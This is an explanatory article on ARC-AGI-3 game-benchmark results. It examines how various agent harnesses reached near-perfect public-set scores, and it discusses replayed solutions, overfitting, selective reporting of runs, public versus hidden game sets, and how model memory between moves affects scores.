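- On lp85 it won all eight levels and scored 84.16%. It took 153 actions on level 6 and between 11 and 23 on each of the others. Level 6 carries 16.7% of the weight, so this one level probably accounts for nearly all of the missing 15.8 points.
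- On tr87 it scored 69.21%, and the first five of the six levels are worth at most 71.4%. It played those five almost perfectly. It then spent 3,962 actions on the last level, where even a win would have added next to nothing.
- On wa30 it scored 22.22%, which is exactly what four levels out of nine are worth at full efficiency.
- On r11l it scored 4.76%, which is exactly 1/21. It won the first level of this six-level game as fast as the baseline required, and nothing after that. All ten people who tried r11l in ARC Prize's study finished it.

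On the last three of these games, the agent was quick while it understood what was happening, then stopped making progress. But on four games it scored above zero but below what the first level alone is worth, so it must have been slow even on the tutorial. Still, the pattern became more pronounced in later models. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could win. After testing GPT-6 Astra in September, it wrote that frontier models behave in a "more binary-like" way, and that a model that has grasped a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. If so, a score of 50% from such a model probably means that it understood about half of what it met. A middling score from a search program more likely means that it won many levels very slowly.

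Symbolica compares its score of 36.08%, which cost $1,005, with a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, which cost $8,900. The 0.25% matches the model's official launch score, which came from the semi-private games. If it is the same result, the two scores come from different software and different games, as in NVIDIA's comparison. The 36.08% also predates the April revision of the scoring rules.

### One game, three games and the last level

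Symbolica's agent scored 97.60% on cn04 and 0.22% on bp35, so showing only one of those games could make it look very good or very bad. If the agent wins a game, it can evidently read the frames, send valid actions, and remember enough to get through every level, which refutes the claim that it can't play such games at all. But one win doesn't give the agent's success rate, and if the builders chose the game because it went well, the win is very little evidence of how the agent does on the other 24.

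Solving three games is also weak evidence that an agent can solve others. Before the launch, developers had only the three public preview games to work with, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Symbolica's approach and a harness from Duke University each solved all three. If those games had been a random sample, an agent that can win only 37% of all games would still win all three about one time in twenty. But developers could study the games while building their agents, so they weren't a random sample and the evidence is even weaker.

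Symbolica's result gives an idea of how far such a record can be trusted. Its agent had beaten earlier versions of all three games, but it averaged 34% on the launch versions, which were among the 25. It scored 77.59% on ft09, 17.14% on vc33 and 7.13% on ls20. The launch versions kept the games' names and basic idea, but ARC Prize had revised them and cut the number of levels in each.

A game's last levels are heavily weighted and also the most informative. An agent has to win every earlier level to reach them, so a false theory like the one Opus 4.7 formed on ka59 has had several chances to fail.

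But the level that separates players who understand a game from those who don't isn't always near the end. In ARC Prize's figures for human players, five of the ten people who tried ka59 won at most one level, and the other five won at least five of its seven levels. Most of the learning seems to happen around level 2. In bp35, the ten best players all won at least six of the nine levels, but only two won the ninth. So an agent that stops at level 2 of ka59 has probably missed the main idea, while one that stops at level 8 of bp35 has done about as well as most people who play it and may have understood nearly everything.

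An agent can understand a level almost completely and still score nothing on it. The Tufa Labs team says in the podcast that its agents often do everything right in ls20 but stop one move short. They bring the matching symbol to the exit and expect to have won, but the player has to take one more step into a space that appears to be outside the maze. The agents decide this is impossible, while people just try it. On the last of the game's seven levels, missing that one move would reduce the score by a quarter.

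## How did agents reach 100% on the public games?

An agent can earn a perfect score on the public games without working anything out. ARC Prize has a program that does this by replaying human moves, which works because the games are deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same result.

Anyone could build such a program, because ARC Prize has published step-by-step recordings of 342 human attempts at these games. The program would replay the recorded win with the fewest actions on each level. Since the human baseline is a median, that win can't have used more actions than the baseline. As long as each level always starts in the same state, the program would score exactly 100%.

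ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and the risk that agents will replay known solutions is not its only reason. *ARC-AGI-3* counts it as task-specific overfitting even when someone who knew the public games configured the agent's harness. By that standard, every result in this section is suspect, because every team could play the 25 games while building its agent. But the standard covers very different amounts of help. An agent given a list of winning moves has nothing to discover, while one given a page of notes on the rules still has to plan, and one given a better memory still has to do nearly all the work. To judge a claim of 100%, a reader therefore needs to know what the agent had when it started, and whether its makers reported their only run or chose among several.

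ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists agents that scored 99.0% on the public games on 15 July 2026, 99.9% on 19 July and 100.0% on 29 July. *Tycho* (2026) describes the last of these, which came more than three weeks before NVIDIA's announcement. Most of these agents had the model write its theory of the game in a form that software could test. Schema, another agent from July, is a good example.

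### Writing the rules as a program

Schema comes from researchers at Impossible Research, UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University. It is a harness in which a language model writes down what it believes about a game as a computer program. The program turns the grid of coloured cells into objects and states how those objects change when the player acts. Given a frame and an action, it predicts the next frame. Play then goes through four steps, which the model can repeat or reorder as it likes:

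1. The model writes the program, or revises it.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. The model picks a target, and a standard search algorithm looks for a sequence of moves that reaches it inside the program. The target may be winning the level, or just getting to a place where the model can test a rule it is unsure of.
4. The harness plays those moves in the real game one at a time. If a frame differs from the prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and reports the surprise to the model.

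Only the fourth step uses actions. On level 3 of ls20, for example, the program had correctly predicted 138 of 139 moves. It missed the move after which the carried symbol turned from orange to blue, because it had no rule that something on the map changed the symbol's colour. Once the model added that rule, the program matched all 139 moves. The search then examined 795 distinct situations, without affecting the score, and found a 15-move route to the end of the level.

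*Schema* tests how much each part matters by removing one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts. The full system scored 72.9%. Removing the check in step 4 caused the largest drop, to 52.4%. In one run without the check, on level 2 of ls20, the agent believed that it could refuel at the same station more than once. The first move of its plan contradicted this, but it played the other 42 moves anyway and ran out of energy. With a prose description instead of the program, the system scored 58.8%, so a good part of its ability doesn't depend on writing the rules as code.

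The smaller differences may be partly luck. In the main evaluation, the full system with the same model averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this test. The test's limit of 2,000 actions per game can't explain the gap, because in the main evaluation the agent won all its levels in these games within 1,000 actions each. A system's reported score can therefore depend a good deal on which run a team reports.

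The scores in the July announcement did come from choosing among runs. As quoted by westurner, a Hacker News commenter, the announcement said Schema reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The unrounded Claude score was 98.98%. Opus 4.8 played all 25 games first. If it scored below 80 on a game, the stronger Fable 5 also played it, and the higher score counted. The GPT-5.6 Sol score came from the same procedure, with extra-high reasoning effort for the first runs and maximum effort for the reruns.

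The researchers stated this rule openly, and it makes sense as a way to save money, since the cheaper model handles the easy games. But it has two problems as a way to measure performance. It gives a second chance only to the games that went badly, so it would raise the total even if the second model were no better than the first. It also requires knowing the first run's score before deciding whether to do another. ARC Prize's human players had one attempt at each game.

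The later paper lists each model's score on each game, so we can estimate how much this rule adds. Opus 4.8 alone scored 86.1%, with six games below 80%. Replacing its scores on those six games with Fable 5's raises the overall score to 96.8%, a gain of almost 11 points. The rule would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 91.8% to 95.7%.

But Schema turned out not to need the rule. In the September paper, Fable 5 scored 99.2% on its own, and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 96.7%. Both are slightly better than the mixed scores from July, though the researchers may have improved the harness in between. Fable 5 completed all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baselines.

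The model received no extra training, and the program can predict a game only after the model has found out how that game works, so this is very different from replaying somebody's moves. The researchers fitted a few features of the harness to ARC-AGI-3, though, such as letting a plan begin with a reset. They say their scores come from the public set because ARC Prize doesn't release the private games for general academic use.

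### A coding agent with a supervisor

NVIDIA originally built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. An evolutionary search improves a program by producing variants and keeping the better ones. In AVO, an agent decides what to change, what to test and what to keep. According to NVIDIA, the agent explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions of a kernel, the best of them up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, an existing kernel.

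The agent works in a loop of inspecting what it has, planning, making a change and evaluating the result. It keeps a memory of what it has learned over a long run. A supervisor monitors progress and can step in when it stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, the company says it kept the same agent and replaced only the tools and the evaluation. AVO scored 100% on the public games with 12% fewer actions than VISTA, another harness.

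NVIDIA didn't design AVO for these games, which counts in AVO's favour. But in kernel work an agent can fail hundreds of times and use what it remembers of the failures, because only the best version counts. Every move counts in a test of first contact, and a memory of earlier attempts at the same game would spoil it. The score of 100.00 doesn't show whether AVO started each game with an empty memory or with notes, or whether this was the first full run or the best of several. Outsiders can't easily find out by running AVO themselves, because its code isn't public. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* points out this difference when presenting its own, open harness.

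Opus 5 may also have learned something about the public games in training. Its training data runs to May 2026, according to a table in *Schema*, and the games came out in March. The data for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 ends by February, before the release, so those models make for a cleaner test. There is no sign that Opus 5 remembered anything about the games, and a perfect score doesn't depend on it, since *Tycho* reports 100.00 with GPT-5.6 Sol as well as with Opus 5.

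NVIDIA's 30% baseline matches the score that ARC Prize measured for Opus 5 on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's minimal harness, whereas AVO scored 100% on the public games with a different harness. The comparison is meant to show the effect of the harness, but the difference in games makes that effect hard to isolate. With the minimal harness, ARC Prize measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If Opus 5 also does better on the public games, its baseline there is higher than 30%, and AVO added less than 70 points. ARC Prize does mention that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

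On the same 25 games, Fable 5 scored about 20% with ARC Prize's minimal harness, 58.7% in Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent), and 99.2% in Schema. So about half of the rise came from ordinary tools for running code and keeping files.

NVIDIA presents its result as evidence that system design can bring out performance that the model doesn't show alone. The scores support that general point but are weaker evidence for AVO's own design. Strands Agents has a reported score of 99.95% with the same model and little more than a command line, text search and files to write in. Tycho, also using Opus 5, won all 183 levels in 6,641 actions. At least on the public games, Opus 5 seems to need a good harness, but not AVO specifically. NVIDIA's title claims "100% on ARC-AGI-3", while the post's introduction describes the result as public-set performance.

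### Playing with notes from earlier runs

Agno, a company that makes software for building AI agents, was the most open about what its agents knew beforehand. Its ARC-AGI-Arcade is a free program in which different models play the public games and write a manual for each game as they go. The agent records how things work, what is dangerous and what it only suspects. In one manual, the agent wrote that clicking a red block reverses gravity but works only once, and that a striped block kills only on its striped side. The agent also corrects entries that turn out to be wrong.

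Bedi distinguishes cold, warm and seeded runs. In a cold run, the agent starts each game with no knowledge of it. In a warm run, it has the manuals from its own earlier runs. In a seeded run, it has manuals that another model wrote. Even a cold agent learns during a game, so by level 8 it has its notes from levels 1 to 7. That is fair because human players also remember the earlier levels.

In its one listed cold run, GPT-5.6 Sol won 180 of 183 levels in 9,422 actions and scored 96.15. Most of the missing 3.85 points must come from the three levels it didn't win, which would together account for 2.2 to 3.4 points if each was the last level of its game. The three warm runs scored 100.00, 94.81 and 100.00.

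One of the runs that started with notes (the warm runs) did worse than the run without them (the cold run). The warm runs average 98.3, about two points better than the cold run, but with only one cold run to compare against, the difference could easily be luck. The action counts are better evidence that the notes helped. The last warm run won all the levels in 7,189 actions, 24% fewer than the cold run needed to win 180 levels.

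The notes made far more difference to weaker models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 without them, then 88.78 on its first run with GPT-5.6's manuals and 96.42 on its second. Grok 4.6 rose from 37.40 to 89.31, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 rose from 7.92 to 83.46 with its run still unfinished. These gains of 50 to 75 points are too large to be explained by chance.

Gemini could evidently read a description of a game, make a plan and carry it out, but it mostly couldn't find out for itself how the game worked. RHAE measures both abilities together, while a seeded run tests only planning and execution. Bedi's main point is that this is useful to companies, because an expensive model can work something out once and cheaper models can then use its notes. He calls Gemini's seeded run three times cheaper than its cold one, because it used 65,000 output tokens (short pieces of text, each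 roughly a word) per game instead of 195,000. That comparison leaves out the cost of having GPT-5.6 write the manuals, which a company would recover only by using them many times.

Bedi argues that the manuals pass on understanding rather than stored solutions. He notes that an agent with a stored solution would win the game lf52, which has the longest documentation, but Gemini gets stuck on level 6 and GLM on level 3. He also gives an example from another game, where GPT-5.6 crossed a diagonal in 18 clicks. After reading a description of it, Gemini crossed it in 7 and won the game in fewer actions than GPT-5.6.

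These examples make it unlikely that the manuals are plain lists of moves, but at least one entry that Bedi quotes gives a fact about a single level rather than a general rule. It corrects an earlier note about where a hazard was on level 6. Even a manual with only general rules would reveal much of what players are supposed to discover. ARC Prize's human players had no manual, so 96.42 can't fairly be compared with the 95.4 that Bedi gives as the human baseline. A person who had read a good guide to each game would probably score above 95.4 too.

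The cold score of 96.15 is therefore the relevant result for how the agent handles games it hasn't seen before, and it is impressive. GPT-5.6's training data ends before the games came out, and the agent had no notes on them. The remaining doubt, which applies to every public-set score, is that the people who built the harness could see the games.

Bedi himself acknowledges in his disclaimers that the scores come from the public set, that the perfect ones come from warm runs, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had beaten ARC-AGI-3. He wrote this in August, before GPT-6 Astra's verified scores on held-out games. He also calls the 100% "the least interesting thing" in his article. The disclaimers matter because Agno gets its scorecards by replaying a recorded run through ARC Prize's server, so a scorecard doesn't show whether the run was cold or warm.

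### The claims compared

All of these scores come from the 25 public games.

| Claim | Score | Games | What the agent had before play | Which run counted | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of human moves | 100% | Public | The winning moves | Any run gives the same result | ARC Prize's own demonstration |
| Schema, July | 98.98% and 95.35% | Public | Tools for writing and testing a program of the rules | Games below 80 rerun with a stronger model or setting, higher score kept | Self-reported |
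| Schema with Fable 5, September | 99.2% | Public | The same kind of tools | One result per game, one model throughout | Self-reported |
| Tycho with GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.00% | Public | A design its makers had chosen in tests with Opus 4.8 | One result reported | Self-reported, with scorecard |
| AVO with Opus 5 | 100.00% | Public | A general coding agent with memory; training data up to May 2026 | One result reported | Self-reported |
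| Agno, GPT-5.6 Sol, cold | 96.15% | Public | No notes on the games | The only cold run listed | Self-reported, with scorecard |
| Agno, GPT-5.6 Sol, warm | 100.00% | Public | Its own notes from earlier runs | Two of three runs; the other scored 94.81% | Self-reported, with scorecard |
| Agno, Gemini 3.7 Flash, seeded | 96.42% | Public | GPT-5.6's notes | The better of two runs; the other scored 88.78% | Self-reported, with scorecard |

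## Does success on public games carry over to unseen ones?

An agent that wins all 25 public games might go on to win nearly every unseen game or hardly any, depending on why it won. An ability to work out unfamiliar games will carry over, but knowledge of these particular 25 won't, whether the model has that knowledge or the people who built the harness do. Winning through such knowledge is task-specific overfitting. In domain-specific overfitting, the preparation helps with any game in the style of ARC-AGI-3 but with little else.

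### What hidden games can expose

If a developer who has played ls20 tells the model to look for two symbols that have to match, that is task-specific overfitting. The advice is useless in an unseen game without symbols, so the agent's score drops and reveals the overfitting.

Now suppose the developer tells the model that the first level is a tutorial, that a shrinking bar shows how many moves are left, and that small shapes in rare colours are often buttons. This is domain-specific overfitting. The advice holds for many ARC-AGI-3 games, including the hidden ones, because one studio built them all to the same rules. The agent will do better on hidden games too, without getting better at anything else. A hidden set drawn from the same pool as the public one can't expose these tricks, because they rely on what the two sets have in common.

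ARC Prize believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmarks with static puzzles. Their hidden puzzles were new but closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model write and solve more puzzles of the same type, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Enough rounds of this would produce millions of practice puzzles, and almost any hidden puzzle would closely resemble one of them.

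ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. Its reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those digits. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly been trained on data that included ARC puzzles and recognised the format.

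That is good evidence of exposure, but weak evidence that the exposure produced the score. The puzzles have been online since 2019, along with a lot of code and discussion that mentions the colours, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web text. ARC Prize itself acknowledges that the training may have been incidental. Knowing the colours isn't enough to solve a puzzle, either. The exposure would matter more if, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) claims, the reasoning of frontier models is tied to how well their knowledge covers a field. That paper dates from January 2026, well before the high scores on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games.

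ARC Prize tried to make ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. According to the technical report, the private games cover a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public games. ARC Prize also released far less publicly than it did for ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. Developers therefore have fewer public games to copy from, and what they copy is less useful on the private games.

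Systems could still overfit to the domain, because the private games have the same grid, seven actions and design rules as the public ones, and also include a tutorial level. ARC Prize tries to address this by limiting its official leaderboard to general-purpose systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. It can enforce this for the harness, which it runs itself, but it has much less insight into what a company used to train a model.

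### New levels of the same game

Researchers who train game-playing agents met this problem years before ARC-AGI-3. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want for training and hold back new ones for testing. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never played.

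The agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and a gap remained at 16,000. The agent that did best on new levels never saw the same level twice in training. The same group repeated the experiment with the 16 games in its Procgen benchmark (2019). Agents with small training sets overfitted in almost all of them, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

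These agents faced only new levels of a game they already knew. Going by those numbers, a small network trained on the 183 public levels of ARC-AGI-3 would have little chance in an unseen game. But the comparison doesn't apply directly to agents such as Schema or AVO, which run on a language model that their builders did not train on the games. If such an agent overfits, the more likely cause is that its builders kept whatever worked on the 25 games they could see.

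CoinRun also provides an example of a fault that a hidden set can't expose. The coin was always at the far right of the level. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the normal game and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. Testing on more unseen levels would not have revealed this as long as the coin stayed in its usual place.

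### From public to hidden puzzles on ARC-AGI-1

In 2024 ARC Prize ran several systems on both public and semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these results:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's method, with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | 102% |
| icecuber, from the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 44% |
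| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 56% |

Icecuber, the winner of the first ARC competition, had the biggest drop. It searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. It contains no language model, so the drop can't be due to training on answers from the web. Either its author had chosen operations that suited the public puzzles, or the semi-private puzzles were harder, or both.

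Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle, refine them and pick the most promising. His score did not drop on the hidden puzzles. It should have if those puzzles were simply much harder, so at least some of icecuber's drop probably came from overfitting. GPT-4o on its own lost almost half its score, but that was only four points and could be chance.

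ARC Prize had meant the sets to be equally hard and wrote that it didn't know why they weren't. The possible reasons it listed include small samples, models that had seen the public answers, overfitted solutions, and a public set made before anyone calibrated the difficulty. A drop in score between two sets doesn't separate these causes. The drop also varied so much between systems that there is no standard amount to subtract from a public score.

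### A harness built on three games

ARC Prize tried a more direct test before it launched ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't been able to see.

Alexis Fox, Junlin Wang, Paul Rosu and Bhuwan Dhingra at Duke University built one of these harnesses. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so a model that keeps all past frames in its prompt soon runs out of room. The Duke harness stores the history outside the prompt and lets the model search it with Python code. For example, the model can check what an earlier click did by comparing the frames before and after it.

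On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* cites these results as clear evidence that such harnesses' performance on games they were built for "does not translate to unseen environments".

The example doesn't fit that conclusion very well. The Duke team had built its harness on three other games, so tr87 and bp35 were both unseen, and the 97.1% on tr87 is a striking case of a harness carrying over to a new game. But the two results show that it carried over very unevenly. ARC Prize describes the scores as extremely bimodal, meaning that they cluster near the top and the bottom. The report gives figures for only these two games, so we can't tell whether most games turned out like tr87, which would mean the harness generalised well, or like bp35.

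Part of the difference is that bp35 is harder for people. In ARC Prize's study, 6 of 12 players finished tr87 and only 2 of 14 finished bp35, though most got well into it. Symbolica's agent, which also ran on Opus 4.6, did well on tr87 and scored next to nothing on bp35. Because two different harnesses failed on the same game, the cause is more likely to be a limitation of Opus 4.6 than a quirk of the Duke design. Agents with newer models have since won every level of bp35.

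The general idea has held up well. Faisal says that Fox and her co-authors later won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026 with a system that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

### The offline competition

The ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, tests agents on games that no competitor has seen. Entries run on a single graphics card for at most nine hours, with no internet connection. Running offline keeps the games from leaking, but it also rules out commercial models such as Claude and GPT, so competitors have to use smaller open models. A low score may therefore be due to the model rather than to unfamiliar games.

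The scores were very low at first. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prizes to the best entries up to 30 June 2026. Tufa Labs won with The Duck, in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model plays by writing and running Python code, much as in the Duke harness. The second-place entry, Reki, shows pictures of the game to a Gemma model, which replies with its next one to four moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports scores of 1.21% for The Duck and 0.87% for Reki.

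Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third with a similar agent called forge, said his checks on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores. He had written extra code to generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but his best-scoring run used none of it. Tufa Labs also found that its model did worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. These results would be expected if the builders had fitted their additions to the public games. A small model might also do worse with many tools, whatever the game.

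Banwait's offline agent, Sarbloh, runs on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. He reports that it won 143 of 183 levels on the public games in one 8.2-hour pass, with an efficiency of 59.4%, and scored 16.53% on the hidden Kaggle games.

This looks like a loss of almost three quarters, but several other things changed as well:

- The 59.4% is an average that ignores the level weights, while the hidden score includes them. Since agents usually fail the later levels, which weigh the most, the weighted public score was probably lower than 59.4%.
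- The nine-hour limit applies to the whole set. If the hidden run covered all 55 fully private games, the agent had about half as much time for each game as on the public set, where it had already run short.
- A part of the program that describes each frame to the model was off in the public run and on in the hidden one. This would normally have helped the hidden score.

Some of the drop is due to measurement and time, and we can't tell from the two totals how much is due to unfamiliar games. A smaller test in the same paper is more informative. Banwait developed his frame-reading program on a few games, then tested it on 23 others he had set aside. Its geometric measurements, such as which areas are enclosed and which shapes match, were correct in all 23. Its guesses about what the objects were for, such as which one the player controls, relied on assumptions about how games work and were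 right only 6% to 50% of the time. Banwait therefore gives the model these guesses labelled as guesses, each with a single move that would test it.

Scores on the hidden games then rose quickly. Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%, about 60 times the score of its June entry, according to Faisal's report on the results of 4 December. Fields Model, the entry of Yi-Chia Chen, came second, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. (In spite of its name, that leaderboard doesn't use the 25 public games. It is the running table that competitors see during a contest, and Kaggle normally keeps separate test data for the final ranking.)

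Frieder's system uses the same Qwen model as Banwait's, which scored 16.53%. In Frieder's system, the model tests its theories of a game with short sequences of moves. It writes confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts to files, so they remain available when its prompt fills up. Nobody trained any weights on the test games.

The winning 72.56% is strong evidence that an agent can learn games that neither it nor its builders had seen. A small weakness in this evidence is that competitors can submit many times and keep the changes that raise their leaderboard score. Over the two Kaggle contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, or about 12 per team. Fitting an agent to hidden games using a dozen overall scores is slow, and the separate final ranking is designed to expose it. No final score was above 72.56%, so an entry that had 75.56% on the running leaderboard must have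 lost at least three points, a small loss compared with icecuber's 22.

However, the competition is a poor test for domain-specific overfitting, because every entrant built an agent to play ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's team trained some of its weights on recordings of its own agents at work. The rules allow such specialisation, but it means the score measures how well a specialised system plays new games of the type it was built for.

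### Which set is harder?

How to interpret a gap between public and hidden scores depends on which games are harder, and ARC Prize has given opposite answers. In its April 2026 technical report, it called the public set "materially easier" and the private games much harder for both people and AI. In its later testing policy, it says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set.

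The policy gives no reason for the change. The April report may have described what the designers intended, while the policy may describe what ARC Prize found after testing more models. Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1, whose sets turned out not to be equally hard. ARC Prize also replaced 15 of the public games in April with new versions, some of which may be harder.

In the only published pair of scores, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the semi-private games (7.78%) than on the public ones (13.33%). These are ARC Prize's results, as listed in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Memory of the public games is unlikely to explain the gap, since the model's training data ends before ARC Prize released them, although early versions of three of the games had been online since 2025.

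But a gap of 5.6 points could easily be due to chance. Suppose a model masters about a tenth of all games and scores zero on the rest. If someone divides the games at random into sets of 25 and 55, its scores on them will typically differ by several points (the standard error of the difference is about 7). Real scores are a little less all-or-nothing, which reduces this figure somewhat, but one model is still not enough to show which set is harder.

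Outsiders can't settle the question with other data. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* entry in a collection of benchmark results at Stanford's AIMS lab, ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set and gives only totals for the others. ARC Prize has also released game-by-game human results only for the public set, so nobody outside the foundation can compare how hard the public and unseen games are for people.

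How suspicious a drop in score is depends on which set of games is harder. Suppose an agent scores 99% on the public games and 85% on the semi-private ones. If the semi-private games are harder, the difference in difficulty might well explain the 14-point drop. If they are easier, the agent should have scored higher on them, and the drop suggests that knowledge of the public games raised its public score. For ARC-AGI-3, the policy treats the two scores as in good agreement if they are within 15 points of each other, so this agent would pass in both cases. The limit for ARC-AGI-2, whose two sets are much closer in difficulty, is 3 points.

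### How much can a perfect record rule out?

Even if the two sets were equally hard and the builders had seen neither, a perfect record on a limited number of games would leave room for failures. Suppose an agent fails a fraction p of all games of a certain kind. Its chance of winning n randomly chosen games in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

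> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent wins all 25 games, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, an agent that fails one game in nine would still win all 25 about one time in twenty. For 55 wins out of 55, the upper limit is 5.3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of games gives nearly the same limits, 12% and 5.5%.) The true failure rate may well be zero in both cases.

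The calculation assumes that the games are a random sample and that neither the agent nor its builders knew them. The public games meet neither condition, because ARC Prize chose them partly for being clear and fun, and every team could study them. The 11% figure is therefore a best case for the claims of 100% on public games, and it applies only to new games that resemble the public ones.

Picking the best of several runs also weakens the result. If a team makes three runs and reports a perfect one, the limit for 25 games rises from 11% to about 15%, assuming failures happen by chance in each run. If the agent always fails on the same type of game, extra runs make less difference.

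The limit of 5% does roughly apply to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games in ARC Prize's own test. If Astra had failed only the last level of one ten-level game, it would have lost 18% of that game's score, or 0.33 points of the total, and scored at most 99.67%. So it must have finished all 55 games, unless some of them are far longer than any public game. Because this was the best of six runs at different reasoning settings, the limit is somewhat higher than 5%.

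Neither limit covers games of a different kind. More wins on ARC-AGI-3 games will lower the possible failure rate on ARC-AGI-3 games, but they give no sample for calculating the rate on anything else. Even within the ARC series, little success can carry over from one test to the next. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. All three tests use coloured grids and rely on core knowledge, and ARC Prize used hidden puzzles for the first two.

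Inkling might be overfitted to static puzzles, or it might lack abilities that only the games require, such as exploring and keeping track of a long history. The software around the model could also be lowering its score. GPT-5.6, which scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, also did badly on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI tripled its score by changing two settings.

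## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

GPT-6 Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with one of ARC Prize's harnesses and 99.9% with the other. The model and the games were the same, and the harnesses differ mainly in how much information the model can keep from one move to the next. Neither harness contains knowledge of particular games, though one built around the public set might.

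### What the model remembers between moves

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next by itself. When it chooses the fiftieth move of a game, it knows only what the harness or the provider's software includes with that request. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness takes a single action from each reply, so a game of 700 moves needs at least 700 requests. With the Standard harness, each one works like this:

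1. The harness sends the model a record of the game so far and the latest frame.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes a visible reply that contains an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness plays the action.
4. The harness adds the reply and the new frame to the record. The private reasoning is lost.

Private reasoning is the long working-out that current models produce before they answer. OpenAI doesn't show it to ARC Prize, so the harness can't copy it into the record.

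The record also had a size limit. According to OpenAI's July description, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 frames. The human baselines for the public games average 94 actions per level and 685 per game. A model that took as many actions as the human baseline would therefore lose its record of the start of an average level before it was halfway through, and would have no record of the tutorial by the time it reached the last level.

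Losing the reasoning may do more harm than losing the frames. Suppose a model suspects that a blue block is either a key or an obstacle. It decides to push the block against a wall, expecting a key to vanish and an obstacle to stay put. If only its visible reply, "up", is kept, then on the next turn it can see that it pressed up and that the block is still there, but not what it was testing. It has to interpret the whole scene again, and may repeat the test or come up with a different theory. Similarly, a model that has found a 15-move route has to find it again after every move unless it wrote the route down.

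The Provider Adapter harness lets the provider's own software manage the model's reasoning and history. The model's private reasoning stays available to it on later moves, though ARC Prize still can't read it. When the history gets too long, the software condenses it into a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. A summary can also leave out something important, but it will probably keep a rule from level 1.

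### OpenAI's two settings

ARC Prize added the second harness after OpenAI published its own test on 29 July 2026. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It looked at Sol's attempts and saw that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, as they are in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

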